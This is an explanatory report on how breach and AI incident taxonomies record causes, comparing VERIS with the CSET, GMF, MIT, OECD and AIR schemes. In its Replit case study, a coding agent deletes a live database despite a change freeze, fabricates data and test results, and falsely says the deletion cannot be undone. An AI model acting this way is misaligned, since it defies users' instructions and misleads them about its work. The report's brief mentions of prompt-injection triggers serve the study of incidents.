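These codes describe different aspects of a breach, so more than one can apply. If an employee steals a laptop full of customer files, both INSD and PORT fit. Recording only one code leaves out either the employee's involvement or the laptop.

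The key to the *Data Loss Database*, another breach list, had a similar problem. Its "Hack" and "Web" codes both covered computer intrusions but differed in whether the data typically became available to the general public. That is an effect of the breach, and it can be the same whatever method the intruder used.

Analysts can't reliably separate the questions afterwards. A 2013 post on the blog rud.is describes an attempt to compare human error with technical hacking by grouping the Clearinghouse's codes DISC, PHYS, PORT and STAT as accidents, and HACK, CARD and INSD as attacks. But PHYS includes theft, so a burglary at a records store would count as human error. Moving PHYS to the attacks group would instead count lost boxes of files as attacks.

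Both of the large US breach lists have moved some information into separate fields. The Identity Theft Resource Center used to list subcontractors and other third parties as a method of data loss, alongside hacking and theft. It later dropped that method and began recording third-party involvement together with one of the other methods. Its list can now show when a breach involved both a supplier and a hacker, as many breaches do.

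In April 2026, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse added a field that names the supplier where a breach began. It also added a layer beneath its old codes that lists 36 specific methods, such as phishing, ransomware and credential stuffing (trying passwords stolen from other sites). An analyst can now see more about a HACK case. But phishing and ransomware often occur in the same breach, so a coder who has to choose one faces the problem Howard and Longstaff found in the list of 24 terms.

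Organisations that report to the US health department must also choose a single type of breach. The form in the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Breach Portal Required Information* offers five: hacking or IT incident, unauthorised access or disclosure, theft, loss, and improper disposal. A separate list covers where the data was, such as a laptop, email or paper. The two lists work well for simple cases. The largest breach reported as a loss in 2024 was a misplaced USB drive with information on 4,265 people, and "loss" plus "other portable electronic device" describes it almost completely.

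It works less well for unauthorised access or disclosure. This type includes both letters sent to the wrong patient and employees looking up the medical records of colleagues, relatives and friends. Better mailing software might prevent the misdirected letters, while the snooping calls for access controls and discipline. Readers can't tell from the number of reports which problem is growing.

The boundary between unauthorised disclosure and hacking is also unclear in places. In the largest unauthorised disclosure of 2024, a company that handled health data accidentally posted it on its own website, affecting about 483,126 people. But the HHS Office for Civil Rights also mentions health information posted on public websites among its hacking incidents, without saying who posted it. The labels are consistent if hackers did, but if staff did, organisations have reported the same kind of accident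 under two types.

Hacking accounted for 534 of the 663 large breaches (81%) but only 885 of the small ones (about 1%). Its share of all breaches was about 1.9%, so the public list of large breaches greatly overstates how common hacking is.

The hacking label doesn't separate phishing from malware either. The location field helps a little, since 164 of the large breaches involved email, but data can also leak from an email account through a misdirected message. The department collects a description of up to 4,000 characters for every breach, and anyone wanting to split the 534 hacking cases by method would have to read those descriptions.

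### The fields of a VERIS record

VERIS, the coding scheme behind Verizon's reports, splits an incident into four main fields, and each can have several values:

- **Actor** is whoever caused or contributed to the incident. An actor can be external, internal or a partner, such as a supplier.
- **Action** is what the actor did.
- **Asset** is what the action affected, such as a server or a laptop.
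- **Attribute** is how the asset suffered.

Actors don't have to be attackers. In Verizon's *2020 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the examples of actors include a criminal who launches a phishing campaign and an employee who leaves sensitive documents in a seat-back pocket.

The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* defines three attributes for Australian state agencies, and an asset can lose one or more of them. It loses *confidentiality* if an unauthorised person sees its data, and *integrity* if someone changes it without authorisation. It loses *availability* if people can't use it when they need it, whether someone deleted it or it has become very slow.

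Most of the rules concern actions, which VERIS's *Threat Actions* divides into seven categories:

| Action | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Malicious software that changes a device's state or function without the owner's informed consent | Spyware |
| Hacking | Deliberately getting round logical security, such as passwords and permissions | Guessing passwords by brute force |
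| Social | Manipulating people | Phishing |
| Misuse | Using trusted access or resources in a way the organisation did not intend | An administrator abusing special privileges |
| Physical | Deliberate human acts that involve proximity, possession or force | Stealing a laptop |
| Error | Something done, or left undone, incorrectly or inadvertently | Misconfiguring a database |
| Environmental | Natural events and hazards in the surroundings | A flood or power failure |

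Every incident has at least one action, and most have several, often from different categories. Coders choose all that apply.

Hacking and misuse can look identical from the outside and can expose the same file, so incident coders separate them by how the person got access. A nurse who looks up a neighbour's medical record with her own login commits misuse, because the hospital gave her that access for another purpose. If she steals a doctor's password to open the record, the action is hacking. Misuse doesn't require malice, so it can also include an employee putting work files on an unapproved device to save time.

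This rule does not fully separate actor from action, because only people whom the organisation trusts to some degree, such as staff and partners, can commit misuse. A finding that misuse is mostly internal therefore partly reflects the definition.

To classify an action as an error in VERIS, coders also need to know what the person intended, and that information may well not be in a breach letter. An administrator who accidentally leaves a database open to the internet has made an error. If the administrator opened it on purpose, or left a default setting in place, and this later proved unwise, it is not an error under VERIS.

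VERIS defines physical actions more narrowly than many security schemes, which often group floods and power cuts with theft. It separates such events from theft, partly because the two need different defences and partly because people estimate their frequency differently.

Within each action category, coders record a *variety*, the specific kind of action. For hacking, this could be brute force or SQL injection (entering database commands into a web form). All the categories except environmental also have a *vector*, usually the path the action took. Malware might arrive by email, and a hacker might reach a database through a remote-access service. The same action can require a different defence if it comes through a different vector.

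For errors, coders instead use the vector field to record why the error happened, which is the closest the action fields come to recording a cause. A coder can choose "misconfiguration" as the variety without knowing the reason for it.

A VERIS variety can be broader or narrower than its name suggests. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *action.hacking.variety.Exploit vuln* defines the hacking variety "Exploit vuln" as covering flaws in code but not misconfigurations or other weaknesses. The definition is part of a project that maps VERIS to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. "Exploit vuln" is also the parent of many more specific hacking varieties, so adding its cases to theirs could count the same breach twice.

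VERIS has three types of actor, seven actions and three attributes, which make 63 combinations before the asset is included. A few are impossible, such as misuse by an outsider. A VERIS grid numbers each combination of actor, action, asset and attribute so that analysts can refer to it. An employee stealing a laptop and a stranger stealing one appear in different parts of the grid, whereas both could be PORT in the Clearinghouse's scheme.

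Coders don't have to fill in all of this. According to the VERIS getting-started guide, the simplest valid record contains a year, a version number, an identifier and confirmation that a security incident happened. The actor, action, asset, attribute and means of discovery can all be "Unknown", so a coder can record an incident without inventing a cause. Howard and Longstaff also let coders mark the success of an action as unknown.

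### One breach, coded several ways

Suppose an employee at a medical billing company receives an email that seems to come from the IT department and types a password into a fake login page. A criminal group uses the password to log in to a file server, which doesn't require a second check such as a code from a phone. The group copies the records of 40,000 patients, then encrypts the server's files with ransomware and demands payment.

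On the health department's form, the company would probably choose "Hacking/IT Incident" as the type and "Network Server" as the location. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse would code the breach as HACK, with either phishing or ransomware as the more specific method. In both schemes, the coded cause leaves out most of the sequence. A researcher who searches for phishing cases will miss the breach if the coder chose ransomware, and vice versa.

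A VERIS coder could keep all three actions:

| What happened | Action | Variety and vector | Asset | Attribute affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee enters a password on the fake page | Social | Phishing, by email | The employee | Integrity |
| The group logs in and copies the records | Hacking | Use of stolen credentials, through remote access | File server | Confidentiality |
| The group encrypts the server | Malware | Ransomware, installed by the intruders | File server | Integrity and availability |

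The actor is external in every row, and the coder could also record that it is an organised criminal group. The employee appears as an asset because VERIS counts people as assets, and phishing works by changing what they do. The login counts as hacking even though the password was genuine, because the group obtained it illegitimately.

With this record, the breach appears in a search for phishing, stolen passwords or ransomware. The attribute field also lets Verizon distinguish this breach from an incident in which the group only encrypted the files, whereas HACK would cover both.

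The VERIS record still has no clear place for the missing second login check. "Exploit vuln" doesn't apply, because the missing check isn't a flaw in the server's code. If an administrator tried to switch the check on and failed, the coder can add an error. But if the server came with the check off and the company never switched it on, the rule about default settings keeps it from counting as an error, and the coder could mention it only in the notes.

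Howard and Longstaff's older scheme does better here. Their chain has a step for the vulnerability, which can lie in the design, implementation or configuration, and a missing login check would fit under configuration. The phishing email is harder to classify. The scheme includes tricking people as a tool, but all three types of vulnerability concern hardware and software, so the employee's mistake has no obvious category.

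The missing check is also the part a security team could most easily fix. In its 2024 investigations, the HHS Office for Civil Rights often found that organisations had introduced stronger login checks only after a breach. Organisations with large breaches commonly reported adding a second check for remote access afterwards. The health department's form has one checklist for such remedies and another for safeguards already in place, but the second has only broad options, such as "technical safeguards". The billing company could truthfully tick that option because its server did require a password.

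### What the extra detail costs

When a breach can have several labels, the percentages no longer add up to 100. Take ten invented breaches:

- Four involve only hacking.
- Three involve phishing, hacking and malware, like the billing company's.
- Two involve only error.
- One involves only misuse.

Hacking appears in 70% of these breaches, social actions in 30%, malware in 30%, error in 20% and misuse in 10%. The shares add up to 160% because the average breach involves 1.6 categories of action, so a pie chart of them would be wrong. It would also be wrong to add the shares for hacking and malware and conclude that every breach involved at least one of them. From those two percentages, a reader could work out only that between 70% and 100% of breaches did. The figure in this example is 70%, because every malware case also involved hacking, but a reader would need the individual records to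 find that out.

The detail also takes effort to collect, and many fields stay empty. The VERIS tools include a script that adds "unknown" values where a record would otherwise be invalid, as the project's technical notes on VERIS explain. An analyst therefore can't tell from an "unknown" alone whether a coder searched the evidence and found no answer or nobody filled in the field.

VERIS's main fields also don't record the order of events. The billing company's record would list actions, assets and attributes separately, without the rows that connect them in the table above. Suppose instead that criminals buy an employee's password from an earlier leak and log in to the employee's email account. They then use the account to send phishing emails to colleagues, one of whom opens an attachment that installs ransomware. The actions are again social, hacking and malware. But this time the criminals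 got in with the leaked password, so stopping the phishing emails would have limited the damage without preventing the intrusion.

The same technical notes, written for version 1.3.2, describe recording the sequence of events as the main feature under consideration for version 2.0. In 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense was using version 1.4.1, so the feature does not seem to have been added. Howard and Longstaff's chain does order the steps within an attack, but a coder would need dates or a written account to order several attacks.

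Some people dislike the terms these taxonomies use. Howard and Longstaff kept the word "hacker" because people understood it, though they acknowledged that it once had a more positive meaning. In 2020, Verizon invited comments from readers who were "still mad because VERIS uses the term 'Hacking'".

Most readers of the DBIR don't want to work through dozens of varieties and vectors, so Verizon groups incidents with similar combinations of codes into *incident classification patterns*. In recent editions, the billing company's breach would probably fall under the System Intrusion pattern, which covers complex attacks that use hacking or malware, including many that end in ransomware. Verizon has changed these patterns over the years, so their totals aren't always comparable between editions.

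The pattern alone is again a single label that leaves out the phishing email. But Verizon assigns the pattern after coding the details, so it can still count the breach under phishing elsewhere in the same report. It can also redefine a pattern and apply the new definition to old records, if the coders recorded the details that the new definition depends on.

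## How AI incident taxonomies record causes today

VERIS coders record who acted, what they did and what it affected in separate fields. AI incident databases have no common scheme like this. Several groups have written their own taxonomies, and some leave out causes.

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies that classify the harm an incident caused from those that classify why it happened. A prominent harm taxonomy is the AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Its coders record whether a harm was tangible (an observable injury, loss or damage), whether it has occurred or may still occur, and which category it belongs to, such as physical health, financial loss or human-rights violations.

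Incidents with the same harm can have different causes. Someone can lose their savings to a fraudster using a cloned voice or to a faulty trading program, and the harm in both cases is financial loss. Harm labels help show who gets hurt and how, but they can't show whether misuse is rising.

### Two cases for comparing the schemes

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. The agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent changes to live systems, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). It also reportedly produced fake data and test results. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent wrongly claimed the deletion was irreversible, which delayed recovery.

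AIID incident 1697 concerns a police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who searched number plate records to find a woman he was seeing and her other partners, and followed them. The city has 46 cameras from Flock Safety, whose software reads the number plates of passing cars so that police can search for them later. The officer pleaded guilty in April 2026 to three misdemeanours, including unauthorised computer access, according to Voice of OC's *Will Costa Mesa Ditch License Plate Surveillance Cameras After Cop Stalking Scandal* (2026). Prosecutors also accused him of 13 improper queries to a state police database. Those queries didn't depend on the plate-reading software, so only part of his conduct makes this an AI incident.

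No account of the Costa Mesa case mentions a misread plate. The cameras apparently worked as designed, whereas the Replit agent did something its user had told it not to do.

### Known and potential technical causes

Outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) describes the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which is designed to record informed guesses without presenting them as facts. Its three linked lists cover what the AI system was for, how its developers built it, and which technical causes may have led to the failure.

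Annotators start with the goal, which is nearly always clear from news reports. They use earlier incidents with the same goal, together with expert knowledge, to choose the likely methods, and then choose the likely causes in the same way. They link each label to a passage in the reports and mark it "known" if they are nearly certain, or "potential" if they have above-average confidence.

In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The annotators took the system's goal, translation, from press reports, which also said that Facebook had switched to neural networks and that Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate. They looked at two earlier translation failures, consulted expert knowledge and chose "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias" as causes. Facebook's engineers might have found other causes,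 but others can check the annotators' reasoning.

In the first batch, researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise labelled 41 incidents, 12.4% of the AIID at the time. They marked 48.68% of the labels as known and the rest as potential. That figure combines goals, methods and causes, and the causes are probably much less certain than the other two. The published averages of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes per incident imply about 304 labels, of which 148 were marked as known. About 149 of the labels were goals and methods. The share of causes marked as known is somewhere between almost none, if all the goals and methods were known, and about 64%, if all the goals but none of the methods were known.

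Annotators who use earlier incidents as a guide can repeat earlier guesses. If one annotator guesses that limited training data caused a translation failure, the next is more likely to guess the same. After ten such incidents, limited training data would look like a common cause, even though all ten labels might rest on the same guess. Anyone counting causes should therefore report "known" and "potential" labels separately, though even that won't help if annotators become overconfident and label guesses as "known".

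The AIID's Replit page shows no GMF labels. An annotator could safely choose software development as the goal and a language model as the method, but would have to label the cause "potential" because the reports don't explain why the agent ignored the freeze. The AIID's editors point to a similar incident, in which Google's Gemini CLI coding tool reportedly deleted a user's files. Annotators would naturally consult it as a precedent, so a labelling mistake in one case could easily spread to the other.

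GMF fits the Costa Mesa case poorly because the causes it lists are technical, and the case may not have involved a technical failure. Annotators can create new tags, so someone could add one for unauthorised use. But an annotator who thought every incident needed a technical cause would have to make up a technical cause for this one.

### Entity, intent and timing

The causal taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository is much simpler. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* gives its three fields:

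- Entity: human, AI or other
- Intent: intentional, unintentional or other
- Timing: pre-deployment, post-deployment or other

The MIT scheme has only 27 combinations, and a coder can usually choose one from a news story. MIT's researchers developed it to classify risks described in documents, and its definitions still reflect that purpose. The entity, for example, is whichever one the source *presents* as the main cause, so a coder can apply the definition correctly and still record the wrong cause if the journalist got it wrong.

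The AIID's Replit page has only MIT labels, and software assigned them as "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment". A coder following the same definitions should label incident 1697 "human", "intentional" and "post-deployment". The scheme therefore separates these two cases well.

Recording only the main cause works less well when a machine and a person both contribute. In Toledo, Ohio, a Flock camera misread a license plate, and police stopped an innocent driver at gunpoint and released a dog that bit him. According to the AI Incident Database's *Flock Safety* page, the department reprimanded an officer for failing to verify the plate. The coder must decide whether the AI or the human was the main cause, and the other cause goes unrecorded.

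"Human" and "intentional" together don't always mean misuse, either. A police force might track activists with a system its rules allow it to use for that purpose. That is deliberate and may well violate rights, but it is misuse only if someone had forbidden it.

MIT also has a domain taxonomy, with seven domains. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as harm-oriented, although two of its domains, "Malicious actors & misuse" and "AI system safety, failures & limitations", are about causes. The Costa Mesa case belongs in both the misuse domain and "Privacy & security", so a coder who has to choose one may pick privacy. Anyone who then counts misuse by domain will miss the case. The entity and intent fields are a better basis for that count, despite their limitations.

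The software assigned the Replit case to the subdomain "Lack of capability or robustness". This label is plausible, but it is a diagnosis. The news reports don't show whether the agent was incapable of following the instruction or was capable of following it and still acted against it.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* describes its labels as covering each incident, and it includes a confidence rating and severity scores for ten kinds of harm. But Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the taxonomies hosted by the AIID (CSET, GMF and the MIT pair) covered the whole database. MIT's scheme can keep up with new incidents more easily because software labels them, so they don't have to wait for an expert.

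### Development, use and malfunction

The OECD wants its common reporting framework to become a global benchmark. The framework uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which raises two causal questions: whether the harm came from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, and whether the system led to it directly or indirectly.

An event can meet the definition whichever answers apply, so a coder can use the definition without recording which ones do. "Use" covers permitted use and misuse. The Costa Mesa searches would count as use, and so would a case in which a doctor follows a system's instructions exactly and harms a patient.

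The Replit and Flock pages in AIM, the OECD's news monitor, have no separate field for cause. Instead, software writes a paragraph explaining why each event qualifies as an incident. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) has structured fields for industry, harm type, business function and the task the AI was doing. Its generated explanation first attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse", then to malfunction alone, and doesn't identify anyone who misused the agent. A researcher who searched these explanations for "misuse" would wrongly include the case.

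AIM can also combine separate causes in one record. The OECD's *AI-Powered License Plate Cameras Raise Privacy and Rights Concerns in the US* (2026) covers both misuse by a former officer who tracked people and a malfunction that shared camera data with federal agencies. In contrast, the OECD's *Milwaukee Police Officer Misuses AI License Plate System for Personal Surveillance* (2026) covers only an officer who used Flock more than 170 times to track his partner and her ex. AIM builds its records from clusters of news stories, so how journalists group events affects which causes appear together in a record.

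The explanations help readers find cases to read. They cannot replace a cause field, because nobody has to choose from a fixed list of values or enter "unknown". AIM also warns readers not to treat its content as the OECD's official view.

### Separate fields for agent incidents

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) comes closest to VERIS in how it separates questions. Kumar and colleagues include these four fields:

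| Field | Values |
|---|---|
| Causal role | The agent acted; the AI was the target; a person acted on its output; someone only elicited a response |
| Disclosure route | Seen in the wild; responsible disclosure; research demonstration; safety failure |
| Trigger | Eight families, including prompt injection through outside content, misuse, conventional software vulnerabilities and autonomous action with no adversary |
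| Realised harm | True only if a real party suffered the consequence |

Separating causal role from harm lets AIR record an attack in which an agent obeyed a malicious email but nobody lost anything. Separating causal role from the trigger also matters, because "the agent acted" applies both to an agent that a hacker hijacked and to one that went wrong without outside interference, and the two need different defences.

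The Replit case fits well. Its labels should be "the agent acted", "safety failure", autonomous action with no adversary, and realised harm. AIR also records how independently the agent acted, which the other AI schemes here don't require. Kumar and colleagues classify the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but was still working on a task a user had given it. They judge this by what the agent did in the incident, not by how the company advertised the product.

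The disclosure field partly records cause. Its "safety failure" label means that there was no adversary, which describes what happened rather than how people found out. If a researcher notices that an agent sometimes deletes files unprompted and reports the flaw privately to the vendor, both "safety failure" and "responsible disclosure" would describe that event. The trigger field can still record that no adversary was involved, and analysts should use that field for this information because the disclosure field may contain "responsible disclosure" instead.

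AIR's curators have labelled all 487 records, but Kumar and colleagues flag the causal role as debatable in 113 of them. The sources don't establish whether safety controls worked in 390 records, and the field for which tools the agent could access is "unknown" in every record. Marking these gaps is good practice, but without the tool data AIR can't yet show whether agents with access to more tools cause more incidents.

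The Costa Mesa case appears to be out of scope for AIR. AIR covers generative AI and physical autonomous systems such as robots, and a fixed camera that reads plates is neither. AIR's fields could handle the case if it were in scope, with "a person acted on its output" as the causal role and "misuse" as the trigger. But a count of misuse in AIR will not include stalking with plate readers, however common it becomes.

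### Why failure and misuse need separate fields

Giving every AI incident one cause label, either "AI failure" or "human misuse", would lose information just as single codes do for breaches. The AIID's entries on Flock include at least ten cases of improper searches by police and six in which officers stopped people after an alert from the cameras. Three of the entries can be sorted like this:

| Case | Did the system work as designed? | Did someone use it for a forbidden purpose? |
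|---|---|---|
| A Costa Mesa officer tracked a woman and her partners | Apparently yes | Yes |
| A misread plate led Toledo police to stop an innocent driver | No | No |
| Police in Jackson Township, Ohio, briefly detained a driver because of an out-of-date entry on a list of missing children | Apparently yes | No |

The Jackson Township case fits neither label. The camera matched the vehicle to the list, but the list was out of date. A coder required to choose one label would have to blame the software or imply that an officer abused it. A fourth combination is possible, for instance if a stalker searched for one car and a misread plate led him to another.

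The AIID has separate fields for developers, deployers and people harmed, but the deployer field identifies who was using the system without showing whether the use was forbidden. The AIID lists both the officer and his police department as deployers in the Costa Mesa case, and it also lists the Toledo department as a deployer. The Replit page includes the agent itself among the alleged developers and deployers of an AI system.

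Breach data show what can go wrong without the extra field. *VERIS Actors*, a section of Verizon's 2024 breach report, reports that the share of breaches involving internal actors rose from 20% to 35% in a year. Of those internal breaches, 73% were in Verizon's Miscellaneous Errors pattern, which includes sending data to the wrong person. Verizon attributes the rise partly to new contributors that document mandatory breach disclosures. Because VERIS records the action separately, Verizon could rule out a surge in malicious insiders. A reader with only the actor field might conclude that employees had become much more dishonest.

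An AI database should likewise have separate fields for "a person was involved" and "a person did something forbidden", and for "the AI was involved" and "the AI failed". Each field also needs an "unknown" value. The Replit case shows that more detailed questions about cause need one too.

### Recording an autonomous agent in VERIS

VERIS could in principle supply these fields, but it was designed for incidents caused by people or natural events. The broadest of its three actor classes, external, includes former employees, natural forces and random chance as well as outside attackers. An AI agent that acts on its own doesn't clearly fit any of the three.

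A coder who tried to record the Replit case would have several options:

| How the coder treats the agent | Actor | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| As Lemkin's tool | Internal | Lemkin had told it not to make changes |
| As Replit's product | Partner | A partner counts as the actor only if it initiates the incident |
| As a kind of accident | External, with random chance | It places a tool the company had chosen to use among outside threats |
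| As something like an employee | Internal | The class covers people, not software |

The partner class seems the least bad choice, because Replit built and ran the agent. But if one organisation's coders choose the partner class and another's choose internal, their figures for insider and supplier incidents won't be comparable. Agent incidents could also increase quickly without appearing as a trend in any of the figures.

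Whether software can be an actor also affects which people VERIS records as actors. According to VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014), the actor field excludes anyone whose only contribution was an error that helped another actor succeed. The engineers who let the Replit agent change live data without approval would therefore be left out if the agent counts as an actor, but might be the main actors if it doesn't.

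The action is just as hard to code. The agent had trusted access and used it in a way the organisation didn't want, which sounds like *misuse* in VERIS's sense. *Error* is probably a better fit, because nobody intended the deletion. VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014) gives unintentional actions the motive value "not applicable". *Malware* is wrong because Lemkin had agreed to run the agent, and *hacking* is wrong because the freeze was apparently an instruction, not a security barrier. The asset and effects are easier to code. The asset was a database, deleting its data was a loss of availability, and the fabricated data could count as a loss of integrity.

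An AI agent that works for an attacker is also hard to classify. The advice to coders in the VERIS schema file *vcdb-merged.json* is to think of hacking as what a person does at a keyboard and malware as what a program does. An agent breaking into a network is a program doing what a person used to do at a keyboard. VERIS lists brute force, network scanning and exploiting a vulnerability under both categories, so these actions don't determine which one applies. Hacking is the better category, because VERIS's full definition of malware involves changing a device without its owner's informed consent, which doesn't describe an agent running on the attacker's own computer. But if coders follow the short advice, they will record some attacks as malware instead of hacking only because criminals have automated them.

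VERIS does not seem to have added values for AI agents. In 2024, Verizon joked that it would not add "Evil AGI" to the actor list that year, and reported that generative AI had not shown up in the attacks in its incident data. The hacking and malware lists in schema version 1.3.6 have no AI-specific values. The public project notes don't mention any either, but they describe an older version, so they are weak evidence about the current one. A coder could still mention the agent in the notes field, but analysts would then have to search the notes to count such cases.

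The Costa Mesa case looks simpler. A police officer who uses his legitimate access to search for his girlfriend's car is an internal actor committing misuse, and the search compromises the confidentiality of the camera data. Flock is a partner, but it did not initiate anything, so it isn't an actor.

Even here, the coding depends on a date that the sources disagree about. Voice of OC, citing the district attorney's office, reports that the officer continued to access Flock data in 2024 after he had lost his job. Police1 reports that he searched for the new boyfriend's car in June 2024 and that the department notified him on 28 June that it intended to dismiss him. New Santa Ana (2026) also says he received notice that the department was going to fire him. By these last two accounts, he was probably still an employee when he made the search.

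If he had already lost his job, VERIS would class him as external. Misuse would no longer fit well, because it requires trusted access. Hacking wouldn't fit well either if he used a login that nobody had cancelled, because it requires getting round a security mechanism. His guilty plea to unauthorised computer access doesn't settle which category applies, since both can involve unauthorised access. A difference of a few days could move the case from insider misuse to an outside attack, even though the police department had the same problem either way.

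### One taxonomy or several

The AIID has deliberately not chosen an official taxonomy. It hosts schemes from outside groups, which remain responsible for them, because reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety can be useful. In their view, conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because companies have to know which events to report, but taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. A police regulator might want to know who misused a system, and an engineer why it misread a license plate, so forcing both to use the same categories would help neither.

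Each scheme covers only part of the database, which limits how well their labels can be combined. Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents, and two groups each label 12% of them, chosen independently. On average, only about 14 incidents will have both sets of labels, far too few to show whether a particular technical failure tends to produce a particular harm. If each group chooses the incidents it finds most interesting, the overlap could be larger, but it would be even less representative of the whole database.

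The time needed to close this gap depends on the scheme. Pittaras and McGregor report that labeling an incident with GMF took 20 to 30 minutes while the annotators were still inventing labels, and about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already existed. The AIID's incident numbers had reached 1,814 by November 2026. Labeling about 1,800 incidents once would take 90 to 150 hours at the faster speed and 600 to 900 at the slower one. Even 900 hours is less than a year of full-time work for one person. However, the estimates come from a small early batch, and the work requires technical experts. Having a second person check every label would roughly double the time, and new incidents keep arriving.

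A single detailed taxonomy for everyone would also have drawbacks, because its designers would have to agree on contested categories in advance and any mistake would affect every user. A more realistic compromise is to apply a few basic fields to every incident and leave detailed questions to parallel schemes. Researchers could then support claims about misuse with a complete set of misuse labels, without an expert diagnosis of the neural network in every incident.

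### Detailed categories and stable ones

Categories that name a technology can become out of date within a few years. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods written before transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". Its owners could keep adding categories, but counts from different years would no longer be comparable.

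A category can also become too broad. GMF has a label for transformer neural networks, which would once have distinguished some language systems from others. In 2026, it would cover nearly all coding agents and chatbots. The label would be accurate, but it wouldn't help explain why one agent deletes a database and another doesn't.

MIT's fields for entity, intent and timing should last much longer because they don't mention any technology, but they group very different events together. The Replit deletion and a chatbot's accidental bad advice about medication can both be coded as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. So can the Toledo misread, if the coder treats the camera as the main cause. Analysts can use these fields to see whether unintentional harms are becoming a larger share of the records, but not to work out what to fix.

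Describing behaviour gives more detail while depending less on current technology. It will still make sense to ask whether an agent needed approval before a consequential action after developers have replaced today's models. AIR's autonomy field describes behaviour in this way, but its list of attack surfaces includes "mcp_server", which names a current way of connecting agents to tools and may soon be dated. In GMF, Pittaras and McGregor instead use general labels, such as "Clustering" rather than the name of one clustering algorithm. These labels last longer than specific ones, but only while the general method stays relevant.

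AIR also keeps the detailed wording for each trigger and uses fixed rules to sort the triggers into the eight broad families. Of the 487 triggers in the current catalogue, 113 (23%) are in the family "other". If many of these involve the same new kind of attack, the curators can add a ninth family and re-sort the old records, as Verizon can with its incident patterns.

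## Whether two coders give the same incident the same cause

People can apply the same clear definition differently. One of Howard and Longstaff's tests for a taxonomy was that an incident should get the same label whoever classifies it. Researchers check this by asking two or more coders to label the same incidents independently, then measuring how often they agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

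The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of incidents to which both coders gave the same label. Suppose two coders each read 100 AI incidents and label the cause of each one as failure or misuse:

| | Coder B: failure | Coder B: misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: failure | 60 | 15 |
| Coder A: misuse | 15 | 10 |

They agree on 70 incidents, so raw agreement is 70%. But two coders who both choose failure most of the time will often agree by chance. Each of them chose failure for 75 incidents and misuse for 25. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have chosen failure for 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of incidents and misuse for 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. Chance agreement is the sum, 62.5%.

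Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the coders got beyond chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Here κ = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20, so these coders achieved only a fifth of the possible improvement over chance.

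At least one coder chose misuse for 40 incidents, but both chose it for only 10. Each coder would still report that 25% of the incidents were misuse. Two coders can therefore report the same total while mostly counting different incidents.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) is similar, but it also works when there are more than two coders or when some coders didn't label every incident. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and in this example it is also about 0.20.

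Researchers disagree about what counts as a good score. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* follows Krippendorff's convention, under which firm conclusions need an α above 0.80 and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. On Landis and Koch's more generous scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", including a score of 0.65, which is too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's convention.

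Kappa also depends on how common a cause is. Suppose two coders independently recognise 80% of misuse incidents and rule out misuse in 90% of the others. If half of all incidents are misuse, they will agree on 75% of incidents and kappa will be about 0.49. If only a tenth are misuse, they will agree on 81%, but kappa will fall to about 0.31. The coders are equally accurate in both examples, so a lower kappa in one database than in another doesn't prove that its coders are worse.

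### Disagreement among security professionals

Security researchers have studied this problem in severity scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns eight judgements about a software flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Analysts judge, for example, whether an attacker could exploit the flaw from anywhere on the internet, and whether the victim must first do something, such as click a link. The organisation that maintains CVSS intends different analysts to give the same flaw the same score.

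*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 196 people who use CVSS would rate the same flaws the same way. Even for very common types of flaw, they disagreed about how an attacker would reach the system, whether a victim had to take part, and whether the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% changed their severity ratings.

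The share of individual ratings that changed could be well below 68%. The researchers planned for each person to rate four flaws. If changing even one rating counts as being inconsistent, and the changes were independent, about a quarter of ratings would have to change to produce the 68%, which is still a lot for people repeating their own work.

The inconsistencies had more to do with the scoring system than with raters' experience or knowledge of its documentation. Wunder and colleagues also found that 30% of participants had never read the documentation. In an earlier study they cite, by Holm and Afridi, 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database. Kumar and colleagues cite audits showing that errors in the same database can change the conclusions researchers draw from it.

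None of these studies measures how well coders identify the causes of breaches. But breach coders also have to decide how an attacker got in and whether somebody was tricked, and CVSS users have a written specification to help them.

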